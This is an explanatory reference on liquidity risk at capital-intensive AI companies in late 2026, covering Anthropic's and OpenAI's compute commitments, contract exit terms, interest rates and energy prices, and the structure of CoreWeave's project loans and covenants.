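# Liquidity risk at capital-intensive AI developers when interest rates and energy prices are high

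## What liquidity risk is and which AI companies carry it

Liquidity risk is the risk that a company cannot make a payment when it falls due, whatever its assets are worth. Any business that spends money before earning it back carries some of this risk. AI developers and the companies that build computing capacity for them carry a great deal, because they spend billions of dollars on chips, buildings and power connections years before customers pay for the result. They fill the gap with investors' money and debt, and they will have to refinance much of that debt later.

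A company is illiquid when it cannot pay a bill that is due, and insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets. (Lawyers in many countries also call a company insolvent when it cannot pay its debts on time.) Time or a short-term loan will usually rescue an illiquid company, while an insolvent one needs its assets to gain value, its owners to put in more money or its lenders to accept a loss.

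### How a solvent company misses a payment

A hypothetical company rents out AI chips. Its chips, buildings and cash are worth $10 billion and it owes $6 billion at 8% interest, so it is solvent by a wide margin. It starts the year with $500 million in the bank. Customers bring in $300 million a quarter after wages, power and other running costs. The company must pay $300 million for new chips in the spring and repay a $1 billion loan on September 30. In October a new building opens, and the cash from customers triples.

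| Millions of dollars | Cash at start | From customers | Interest | Chips and loan repayment | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 500 | 300 | −120 | 0 | 680 |
| April–June | 680 | 300 | −120 | −300 | 560 |
| July–September | 560 | 300 | −120 | −1,000 | −260 |
| October–December | −260 | 900 | −100 | 0 | 540 |

This company is $260 million short on September 30, even though its annual budget shows $540 million left at the end of December. A lender due to be paid on September 30 will not be much reassured by the December balance.

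In ordinary times the company would borrow the $260 million, since a bank has good reason to lend to a company whose assets exceed its debts by $4 billion. Liquidity risk is largely the chance that nobody will lend when the company needs the cash, perhaps because lenders doubt that used AI chips are worth what the accounts show, or perhaps because they have problems of their own. Selling assets is a poor substitute for borrowing because a data center takes months to sell, and the buildings and chips often already secure other loans, so the owner needs those lenders' consent. A hurried sale can also make the company insolvent. If it had to sell all its assets at half their value, it would have $5 billion against $6 billion of debt.

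Conversely, an insolvent company can keep paying its bills for years if it has cash and no large debt falls due. A reported loss also doesn't measure how fast a company is using up its cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, provides an extreme example. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced a loss of about $80 billion to notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The notes gained value as the shares did, and accounting rules require the company to record that gain as its own loss. This loss used no cash, and the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion.

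### Four kinds of company and where their cash comes from

The model developers Anthropic and OpenAI train AI models and sell access to them. So far, they have received much more cash from investors who buy shares or convertible notes than from subscriptions and usage fees. Neither has a public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* that such developers could not support large infrastructure financing on their own. They sign contracts for capacity with bigger companies, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness."

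Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still held $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reading, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing in coming years. It is unlikely to miss a payment soon. Its liquidity risk comes later, when the payments grow and it must meet them with revenue that is now only forecast. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on audited accounts made public by the journalist Ed Zitron. Some of those costs, such as pay in shares, probably took no cash, but the gap is so large that OpenAI can stay liquid only while investors or lenders keep covering it.

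A neocloud is a newer company that rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them. CoreWeave, the best known, buys chips mostly from Nvidia, installs them in data centers and rents the computing power to model developers and large technology companies under contracts that run for several years. Its lenders rely on those contracts and the chips themselves for repayment. Many of the loans are delayed draw term loans, which let the borrower draw an agreed amount in stages as it buys equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh likens borrowing against chips to aircraft leasing, where a long-lived machine earns predictable rent, but he calls the analogy imperfect because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and a new generation of chips can make it obsolete. A neocloud also has no older, profitable business to draw on when a customer pays late.

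Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle. They collect cash every day from advertising, software, retail or cloud services, and they can sell bonds quickly because rating agencies put them in the safer group of borrowers. However, Van Nieuwerburgh finds that capital spending at the five largest is taking up a growing share of the cash their operations generate. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Raising money by choice, with time to spare, is much less serious than needing it urgently, but it means that even these companies now depend to some degree on outside investors' willingness to fund them.

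Data center landlords own the land, the building and the power equipment, and the tenant usually brings the chips. Some landlords are private developers or infrastructure funds. Others are real estate investment trusts, property companies that receive a tax exemption in exchange for paying out at least 90% of their taxable income to shareholders. This leaves the trusts little spare cash, so they have to raise money to build more. Rent from a strong tenant on a long lease is among the most dependable kinds of corporate income, so lenders finance a large part of the property. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt on buildings and power infrastructure at 70% to 80% of their value. Many of these sites have a single tenant, so if that tenant stops paying, the landlord has no other rent from the site.

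The categories overlap in practice. SpaceX, for instance, owns the model developer xAI and also rents computing clusters to Anthropic, a competitor.

### Who pays whom

People and businesses pay model developers for AI services. A developer spends much of that money on computing power from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, which pays for chips, rent and electricity. The cloud company's landlord pays its builders and then repays its lenders over decades.

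A single supplier can account for a large share of a company's costs in this chain. Close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic spreads its purchases more widely. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists agreements with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX. Even so, several suppliers share the same few customers, and Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers themselves depend on a small number of large model developers. If one of those developers paid late, a hyperscaler could cover its own rent with revenue from advertising or software. A neocloud that had rented most of its chips to that developer might have no other income to cover its rent, and the shortfall would then pass to its landlord and lenders.

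Hyperscalers own some of their data centers and lease the rest. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that when demand for computing falls, a hyperscaler may protect itself by moving work out of leased buildings and into its own. The landlord then risks losing its tenant, and the tenant's excellent credit rating does not reflect that risk, since a tenant can pay all its rent and still decline to renew.

Lenders and investors outside the chain also fund the buildout, which could not proceed at its present size without them. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will require about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside capital. The bank expected about $800 billion to come from private credit, meaning investment funds that lend directly to companies.

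### Why the money goes out first

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a benchmark 200-megawatt campus, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. Construction at about $11 million per megawatt comes to $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. He assumes that 70% of the capacity, or 140 megawatts, serves AI chips. At about $40 million per megawatt, the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion. The total is roughly $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

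Almost all of this spending comes before any revenue. The owner has to secure land, permits and a grid connection, which Van Nieuwerburgh says can take several years, then pay builders as the work proceeds, and then pay for the chips. Nobody can sell the chips' output until they are running, and the revenue then arrives month by month over the life of the contracts. The equipment ages fastest. If the chips bring in revenue for five years, their owner must recover about $1.1 billion a year from customers to get back the $5.6 billion, before paying for electricity, rent or interest.

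At Hyperion, a data center that Meta will occupy, the wait is more than three years. Beignet, the joint venture that owns it, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, and the debt runs until 2049. Meta's first lease begins in 2029, when the site should start operating. Builders commonly borrow enough at the outset to cover interest during construction, so the gap is not an emergency if the work finishes on time. If the work is delayed, interest continues to accumulate and reduces that reserve.

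### The basic terms of credit

Beignet raised its money by selling bonds, which are pieces of a debt that investors can buy and resell. A loan is a contract with one or more banks or funds, and it usually gives those lenders closer control over what the borrower does. The sum borrowed is the principal, and the borrower must repay it by the maturity date. Most large companies plan to repay a big debt by refinancing, which means borrowing again, rather than by using their savings. They can do this only if someone will lend to them when the debt falls due.

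A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. Suppose a bond will pay $105 in one year. A buyer who pays $100 for it earns 5%. If worried holders push the price down to $98, a new buyer earns about 7.1%. The company still owes $105, but it would have to offer close to the higher yield on any new bond, so lenders and finance directors watch the prices of existing debt.

Small differences in yield matter on large debts, so investors measure them in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point. Beignet's bonds yielded 6.58% at issue. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this was at least 100 basis points more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. On $27 billion of debt, 100 basis points is $270 million a year.

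A credit rating is an agency's opinion, in letters, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's scale runs from AAA down to D for default. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and BB+ and below are junk. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so a company downgraded to junk immediately loses some of its possible lenders. Beignet's bonds got an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

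Interest can be fixed or floating. A fixed rate stays the same until maturity, so changes in market rates affect the borrower only when it refinances. A floating rate equals a benchmark plus a margin, and in the United States the benchmark closely follows the central bank's policy rate. On a $1 billion floating-rate loan, a 25 basis point rise adds $2.5 million a year in interest, starting within months.

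### Interest rates, inflation and energy prices in late 2026

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its policy rate in September 2026 and held it at 3.75% to 4% in October (Lichtenberg, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, 2026). "Almost all" of its officials thought that further increases would probably be appropriate. By December 1, investors had fully priced in another quarter-point rise at its December 8–9 meeting (Morningstar, *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations*, 2026). Three days later, data showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain. MarketPulse's *US payrolls fall by 6,000 in November* still described the December increase as likely, but saw a weaker case for rapid increases in 2027.

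Inflation explains the Federal Reserve's stance. The Fed's preferred price index rose 3.8% in the year to October, against a target of 2%. Stuttaford (2026), in *Conflicting Pressures*, suggested that alarm about AI companies' borrowing might have helped government bonds hold their value despite this inflation.

To borrow long-term, a company must pay more than the yield on long-term US government bonds, or Treasuries. The difference is its credit spread. On December 4 the 10-year Treasury yielded 5.05% and the 30-year 5.39%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026), in *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低*. Borrowing is expensive even after accounting for expected inflation, since 10-year Treasuries that compensate holders for inflation yielded 2.93% a day earlier, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

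Oil was expensive in autumn 2026, but natural gas, which fuels about 40% of US electricity generation, was cheap. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, averaged $114 a barrel in September, when attacks disrupted Saudi exports, compared with $69 in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). It fell to $95.44 by November 27, according to AsiaOne's *Oil notches first weekly gain in November on supply fears* (2026). The agency's November forecast put natural gas at $2.87 per million British thermal units for the winter, 16% below its October forecast, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026).

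Little of the electricity that data centers use comes from oil, so expensive oil affects AI companies mostly through inflation and interest rates. Their power bills depend heavily on where they build. EIA expected US wholesale electricity to average $52 per megawatt-hour in 2026, up 11% from 2025. It expected prices to rise 41% in the PJM grid, which serves the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, and to fall 23% in the Northwest.

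## Listing what the company must pay, and how firmly it is bound

A schedule of obligations lists everything a company has promised to pay and when each payment is due. Companies that sell shares or bonds to the US public disclose most of these figures in their annual and quarterly reports, or in a prospectus if they are new to the market. But the figures are scattered, and many of the largest are missing from the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes on a given date.

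### Where to find the obligations

Under accounting rules, a company generally records a debt only once the other side has done its part. A $1 billion loan goes on the balance sheet because the company has received the money. If the company promises to buy $1 billion of computing power over the next five years, the supplier has delivered nothing yet, so the promise appears only in the notes to the accounts. Many such promises are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less.

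| Obligation | Where it appears | On the balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and bonds | Debt note, with repayments for each of the next five years | Yes |
| Leases already running | Lease note, with payments by year | Yes, at a discounted value |
| Leases signed but not begun | Usually a sentence or two in the lease note | No |
| Take-or-pay computing contracts | Commitments note, and management's discussion of liquidity | No |
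| Chip orders | Commitments note, often merged with other purchases | Not until delivery |
| Construction contracts | Commitments note | Only for work already done |
| Guarantees of other companies' debts | Guarantees or contingencies note, as a maximum | Usually only a small estimated cost |

The schedule needs a column for each of the next five years and one for everything later. Each payment goes in at its full cash amount, which for leases can be much larger than the figure on the balance sheet. A lease at $100 million a year for 15 years costs $1.5 billion in cash, but at a 7% discount rate it appears as a liability of about $911 million. Tables of debt repayments often leave out interest, so the analyst has to add it. Guarantees and contracts without a fixed price are best kept on separate lines, because nobody knows how much the company will have to pay or when.

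The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which about $660 billion, or two-thirds, was off the balance sheet. A lease goes onto the balance sheet when the landlord hands over the space, and many of these data centers are unfinished. Most of the off-balance-sheet rent takes no cash this year, because a tenant normally starts paying when the building opens. An analyst therefore needs the opening dates to assign the rent to the right period.

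Some obligations are easier to find in the other party's accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and landlords and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai by name, although the total it reports may include this commitment.

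### How a company can get out of an obligation

The easiest contract to leave is one the buyer can end by giving notice, since it then owes only the payments due during the notice period. Other contracts allow cancellation for a fee. A buyer of chips, for example, may lose its deposit, and the fee often rises as the delivery date approaches. Some contracts lapse if the supplier fails to meet a condition, such as raising the money for a building. This can free the buyer from a large payment, but it can't choose when that happens.

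A right to resell or sublet is weaker than a right to cancel, because the buyer still owes the full amount and recovers only what someone else will pay for the capacity. A company that owes $100 million a month and can resell at 60% of the price still loses $40 million a month. In a slump the resale price would probably be much lower, because other companies with excess capacity would also be selling.

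If a company has a take-or-pay contract without resale rights, or a lease that neither side can cancel, it can get out only by renegotiating. Debt is the hardest obligation to escape, because missing one payment usually allows the lender to demand the whole loan at once, and other lenders may then have the right to demand full repayment of their loans too.

Whether renegotiation works depends largely on how much the supplier needs the customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's commitments equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue and about 23 times the revenue of Nscale, a neocloud. Such suppliers have a strong reason to accept less rather than lose the customer, though they may have lenders who will not wait. The figure is about 4% for Alphabet, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. All three could afford to insist on full payment, but they are also Anthropic shareholders.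 Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so pushing Anthropic into default would probably cost Amazon more than giving it time to pay.

### Anthropic's commitments by year

Anthropic's total has changed several times in a few months. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that a confidential draft of the prospectus put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. An amendment on November 2 gave $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total was $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment. Anthropic had enlarged several contracts in the meantime, but the later totals also cover more suppliers, so the increase from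 September overstates new spending.

EconoTimes' figures give this schedule:

| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | 70.7 | 8% |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | 380.9 | 42% |
| 2031 – 2045 | 449.3 | 50% |

Half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030 and has almost no bearing on whether Anthropic can pay its bills in 2027 or 2028. But the payments rise quickly, from $70.7 billion in the first twelve months to an average of about $117 billion a year from then through 2030. At that average, the first three years would cost about $305 billion, a third of the total. They would probably cost somewhat less, since new capacity arrives gradually and the later years should be the most expensive.

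The total also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under contracts without a fixed value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Much of this appears to be for computing on Google's own AI chips. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reported an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for that computing, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

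Zinner also set out how Anthropic could end its main contracts. The table combines those terms with the amounts in the November 2 amendment, except for the Broadcom figure, which comes from the September draft.

| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Runs until | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
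| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy; can also drop capacity never delivered |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about 161.2 | not known | None, unless one side defaults |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity. A construction delay would therefore postpone some of Anthropic's payments, along with the revenue it hoped to earn from the new computing power.

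Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) put the commitments that Anthropic could terminate, or that depended on unmet conditions, at $213.8 billion across all suppliers, 24% of the $895.4 billion total at the time. The conditions include suppliers finding financing, securing sites and getting regulatory approval. Anthropic had much less freedom over the payments due in the first twelve months than over later ones, since only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments, or 6%, could be terminated or was conditional.

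Anthropic's largest recorded debt requires little cash for its size. At the end of September, its balance sheet showed $130.5 billion of convertible notes, all held by Amazon, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These appear to be the interest-free loans whose principal Zinner puts at $6.2 billion. The rest reflects the rise in Anthropic's share value. If the notes mature unconverted, Anthropic owes the principal, which Amazon can recover by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

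### The SpaceX contract

The SpaceX contract is the largest known commitment that Anthropic can leave at short notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how its terms changed. As of June 2026, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all, to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice.

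By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The deal now consists of two agreements. Either company can give 90 days' notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

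If Anthropic leaves at the first opportunity, it will pay at most $18.6 billion from December on, which is $3.1 billion a month for the six months from December to May. A schedule that lists the full $120.5 billion as a firm obligation would greatly overstate what Anthropic must pay.

The exit also makes the first-year total less certain. Anthropic could avoid paying SpaceX about $12.4 billion from June to September 2027, yet it classed only $4.3 billion of its first-year commitments as conditional or open to termination. It must have either counted the payments for those four months as firm, perhaps because it can't give notice yet, or left them out. If it counted them as firm, the unavoidable part of the $70.7 billion is at least $12 billion smaller than it looks.

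If Anthropic left the contract, it would save money but lose computing power that it uses to serve customers or train models. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and it told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other users because advanced computing was scarce. If SpaceX left, Anthropic might have to replace the capacity at short notice and at a higher price. The clause also creates a liquidity risk for SpaceX, which received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

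### Anthropic's cash and its customers

Anthropic held $131 billion at the time of its first public filing, which contained accounts to the end of June. Williams (2026) found in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. On November 20, Anthropic completed its first sale of shares to the public, raising about $91.6 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares directly. These sums total about $249 billion, ignoring fees and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June. That is three and a half times the commitments due in the first twelve months.

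Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would collect about $288 billion. Added to the $249 billion, this would cover the $451.6 billion of commitments due by then and leave about $85 billion, or $20 billion a year, for wages, taxes, extra computing and everything else. If revenue instead averaged 30% below that level, none of the $85 billion would be left. Part of the $150 billion to $175 billion outside the official total would also fall due in those years.

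A fall of that size is possible because Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, equal to about 15% of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the following year. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years, which would narrow that gap.

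So far, customers have mostly used this freedom to buy more. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. This is strong evidence of demand, but it comes from a period of extraordinary growth and is a poor guide to how customers would behave in a recession or after a rival released a better model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss.

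That loss shows how expensive flexible contracts can be. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A developer that avoided long commitments would have fewer fixed bills in a slump, but it would use up more cash in the meantime and might run short of capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected. Outsiders can't check those forecasts, so they can't tell whether the plan is cautious enough.

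Suppliers have also promised Anthropic money. Zinner describes up to $20 billion from Google, available until the end of 2030, and up to $15 billion from Amazon. Google can defer its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money in stages as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Google's amount could also fall by as much as $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering, which it did. Counting these sums as cash in a bad year would be unwise, because falling revenue could delay them.

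Anthropic can pay the rent on Broadcom's chips by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This is vendor financing, credit that a supplier gives its customer to buy the supplier's own equipment. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so the notes reduce Anthropic's cash payments in the early years and increase them later. Each $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion. An analyst should count rent paid with notes in the year the notes fall due and add the interest.

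### What is known about OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI is harder to assess in this way because most of the known figures come from announcements and press reports, which tend to give only a total and an end date. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That month the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the funding it needed by 2030. Both figures are useful as history but are poor guides to OpenAI's current position.

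The $1.4 trillion included both signed contracts and looser plans. OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and its contract with Oracle was reportedly worth about $300 billion, for a total of about $588 billion. Much of the rest consisted of projects with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that the companies had announced in gigawatts of capacity. The agreement with Nvidia was still only a letter of intent, which OpenAI could abandon far more easily than a take-or-pay contract.

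In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure for its spending on computing, about $600 billion through 2030. This gives a better idea of what OpenAI might have to pay this decade than the $1.4 trillion figure, which covered a longer period. Because the periods differ, the lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI had cancelled $800 billion of contracts.

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion of new committed capital and revenue of about $2 billion a month, compared with $13.07 billion for all of 2025. The new capital would fill almost 60% of the gap HSBC estimated if all of it arrived and the bank's other assumptions held, but some of it was conditional, including $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon had pledged. These figures are at least half a year older than Anthropic's, and both companies' finances have been changing quickly.

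How long $122 billion would last depends almost entirely on when the computing payments fall due. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, and at that rate the money would last nearly six years. Spending $600 billion on computing over five years would average $120 billion a year. If OpenAI spent that much each year and its revenue stayed at $24 billion a year, the money would run out in about 15 months.

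## Finding which debts are paid from which cash

At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $3.32 billion of cash, according to its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). Nearly a third of it, $1.08 billion, was restricted, so CoreWeave could spend it only on particular things, such as the debts of a particular project. CoreWeave also had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year. Comparing that debt with the whole $3.32 billion would be misleading because CoreWeave couldn't use the restricted cash to pay just any debt.

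Companies that finance AI computing often put each project in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns the project and borrows against it. The parent company owns the vehicles and issues its own shares and bonds. A vehicle's cash pays that vehicle's running costs and debt first, and only the remainder reaches the parent. Suppose a company reports $1 billion of cash, but the parent holds only $300 million of it and two vehicles hold the rest. If the parent has to repay a $500 million bond tomorrow, it is $200 million short, and it can't take that money from the vehicles unless their lenders' terms allow it.

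Lenders to a vehicle usually accept a lower interest rate because they have first claim on its contracts and equipment. The parent's bondholders rely on what remains after those lenders are paid.

### How a delayed draw term loan works

CoreWeave finances most of its projects with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), numbered 1.0 to 5.5, which it draws in stages as equipment arrives. A subsidiary borrows the money, owns the chips and collects what customers pay to use them. Under DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, the subsidiary can draw until the end of June 2027 and pays 0.5% a year on the amount it hasn't drawn.

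The loan covers only part of the equipment's cost. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares all seven of CoreWeave's agreements and finds that the share ranges from 60% to 90%. In the newest, DDTL 5.5, it is at most 70%. If the subsidiary needs $1 billion of equipment, the lenders provide up to $700 million and the parent has to find at least $300 million.

An undrawn loan of this kind is therefore a poor reserve for emergencies. At the end of September CoreWeave had about $5.3 billion left to draw on its three newest loans, but it could borrow that money mainly by buying more equipment. Drawing the last $1.0 billion of DDTL 5.5 would take about $450 million of the parent's own cash, and none of the money drawn could pay the interest on the parent's bonds.

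Once the chips are running, customers' payments go into an account that the lenders control. CoreWeave (2026) sets out the order of payments, often called a waterfall, in its annual report for 2025. Operating expenses come first, then administrative fees, then the interest and principal due. CoreWeave receives the remainder each month or quarter, but only if the subsidiary is not in default and is meeting its covenants, which are loan conditions whose breach gives the lender extra rights.

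The most important covenant is usually a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available to pay debt in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. DDTL 5.5 requires a ratio of at least 1.35, starting no later than the end of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The table shows a hypothetical vehicle with the same minimum, in an ordinary month and in a month when customers pay 10% less.

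| Millions of dollars | Ordinary month | Customers pay 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| From customers | 50 | 45 |
| Running costs and fees | −12 | −12 |
| Interest and principal | −28 | −28 |
| Left over | 10 | 5 |
| Coverage ratio | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Released to the parent | 10 | 0 |

In the bad month, the lenders still receive everything they are due. But the 10% fall in customers' payments makes the vehicle fail its test, so the remaining $5 million stays in the account and the parent receives nothing from the project.

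The parent may also have to put money in. Many agreements include an equity cure, which is a right to fix a failed test by adding cash from outside the project. If the lenders count that cash toward the ratio, getting back to 1.35 takes $4.8 million. The parent would then go from receiving $10 million to paying almost $5 million, possibly while its other projects are also struggling.

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0 defines available cash as money the borrower has received from customers or from interest rate hedges. Unpaid invoices, new loans and shareholder contributions don't count. A customer that pays 60 days late can therefore lower the ratio even if it pays in full.

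Lenders also require reserves. The subsidiary behind DDTL 4.0 must hold enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal, hedge payments and operating costs. This gives it time if a customer pays late, but it also means that CoreWeave's total includes cash it can't freely spend. For DDTL 3.0, CoreWeave's amended agreement sets the minimum in dollars, at $100 million until August 2027, $75 million for the following year and $50 million after that.

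That amendment shows what can happen when a project runs late. On December 31, 2025, lenders agreed to postpone DDTL 3.0's first coverage tests and to allow CoreWeave unlimited equity cures until October 28, 2026. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) attributed the changes partly to CoreWeave's expected delivery schedules. The lenders had good reason to be patient because demand for computing was strong and the chips were still arriving, but they might be less patient with a project whose customer had left.

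Nearly all of CoreWeave's project loans are amortized, meaning that they are repaid in instalments. This reduces the risk of a single large payment at maturity, like the one on the $1 billion loan that caused the hypothetical company at the start of this reference to fail. But principal then falls due every month or quarter, whether or not credit markets are open.

If a subsidiary defaults, its lenders can demand the whole loan at once. Their security is the subsidiary's shares and nearly everything it owns. Under DDTL 5.0 they can also charge a premium for early repayment in the first three years, even if they demanded the repayment. The premium is 2% of the principal in the second year and 1% in the third. If the project's own cash falls short, the lenders can claim on the parent company only if they have the right to do so, which is called recourse.

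### CoreWeave's seven loans

The balances and terms below come mainly from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Loan | Owed at end of September ($ million) | Repayments | What sets the amount | Parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 1,139 | Quarterly | Fixed schedule | Yes |
| DDTL 2.0 | 2,796 | Quarterly | Coverage of 1.40, or chip value | Yes |
| DDTL 2.1 | 2,494 | Quarterly | Same, but with a minimum | Yes |
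| DDTL 3.0 | 2,323 | Monthly since April 2026 | Fixed schedule | Sources differ |
| DDTL 4.0 | 4,583 | Monthly by mid-2027 | Fixed schedule | No |
| DDTL 5.0 | 2,749 | Monthly from November 2026 | Fixed schedule | Yes |
| DDTL 5.5 | 1,555 | Monthly from February 2027 | Fixed schedule | Yes |

The seven loans add up to $17.6 billion. CoreWeave's total debt was about $47.5 billion, so the remaining $30 billion or so was either debt of the parent company or equipment financing from suppliers. No single project's cash is set aside to repay that $30 billion.

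Unlike the 1.35 minimum in DDTL 5.5, the 1.40 test in DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 determines how much the borrower must repay. Each quarter, the borrower pays enough to keep the cash still to come from its contracts at 1.40 times the interest and principal still owed. A second formula limits the loan to a share of the chips' depreciated cost, and the borrower pays the larger of the payments the two formulas require.

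Ignoring interest, suppose a borrower owes $1 billion and its contracts will bring in another $1.4 billion after costs. Over the next quarter it collects $200 million, leaving $1.2 billion still to come. If remaining contract cash must be 1.40 times debt, that $1.2 billion supports $857 million of debt, so the borrower must repay $143 million, or $1 of principal for every $1.40 it collects.

This makes repayment fast when contracts are shorter than the loan. CoreWeave repaid $1.85 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026 and another $394 million in the third quarter, or 44% of the balance at the start of the year. Equal instalments would have been around $265 million a quarter. Lenders get their money back early, but CoreWeave has less cash left over in the meantime.

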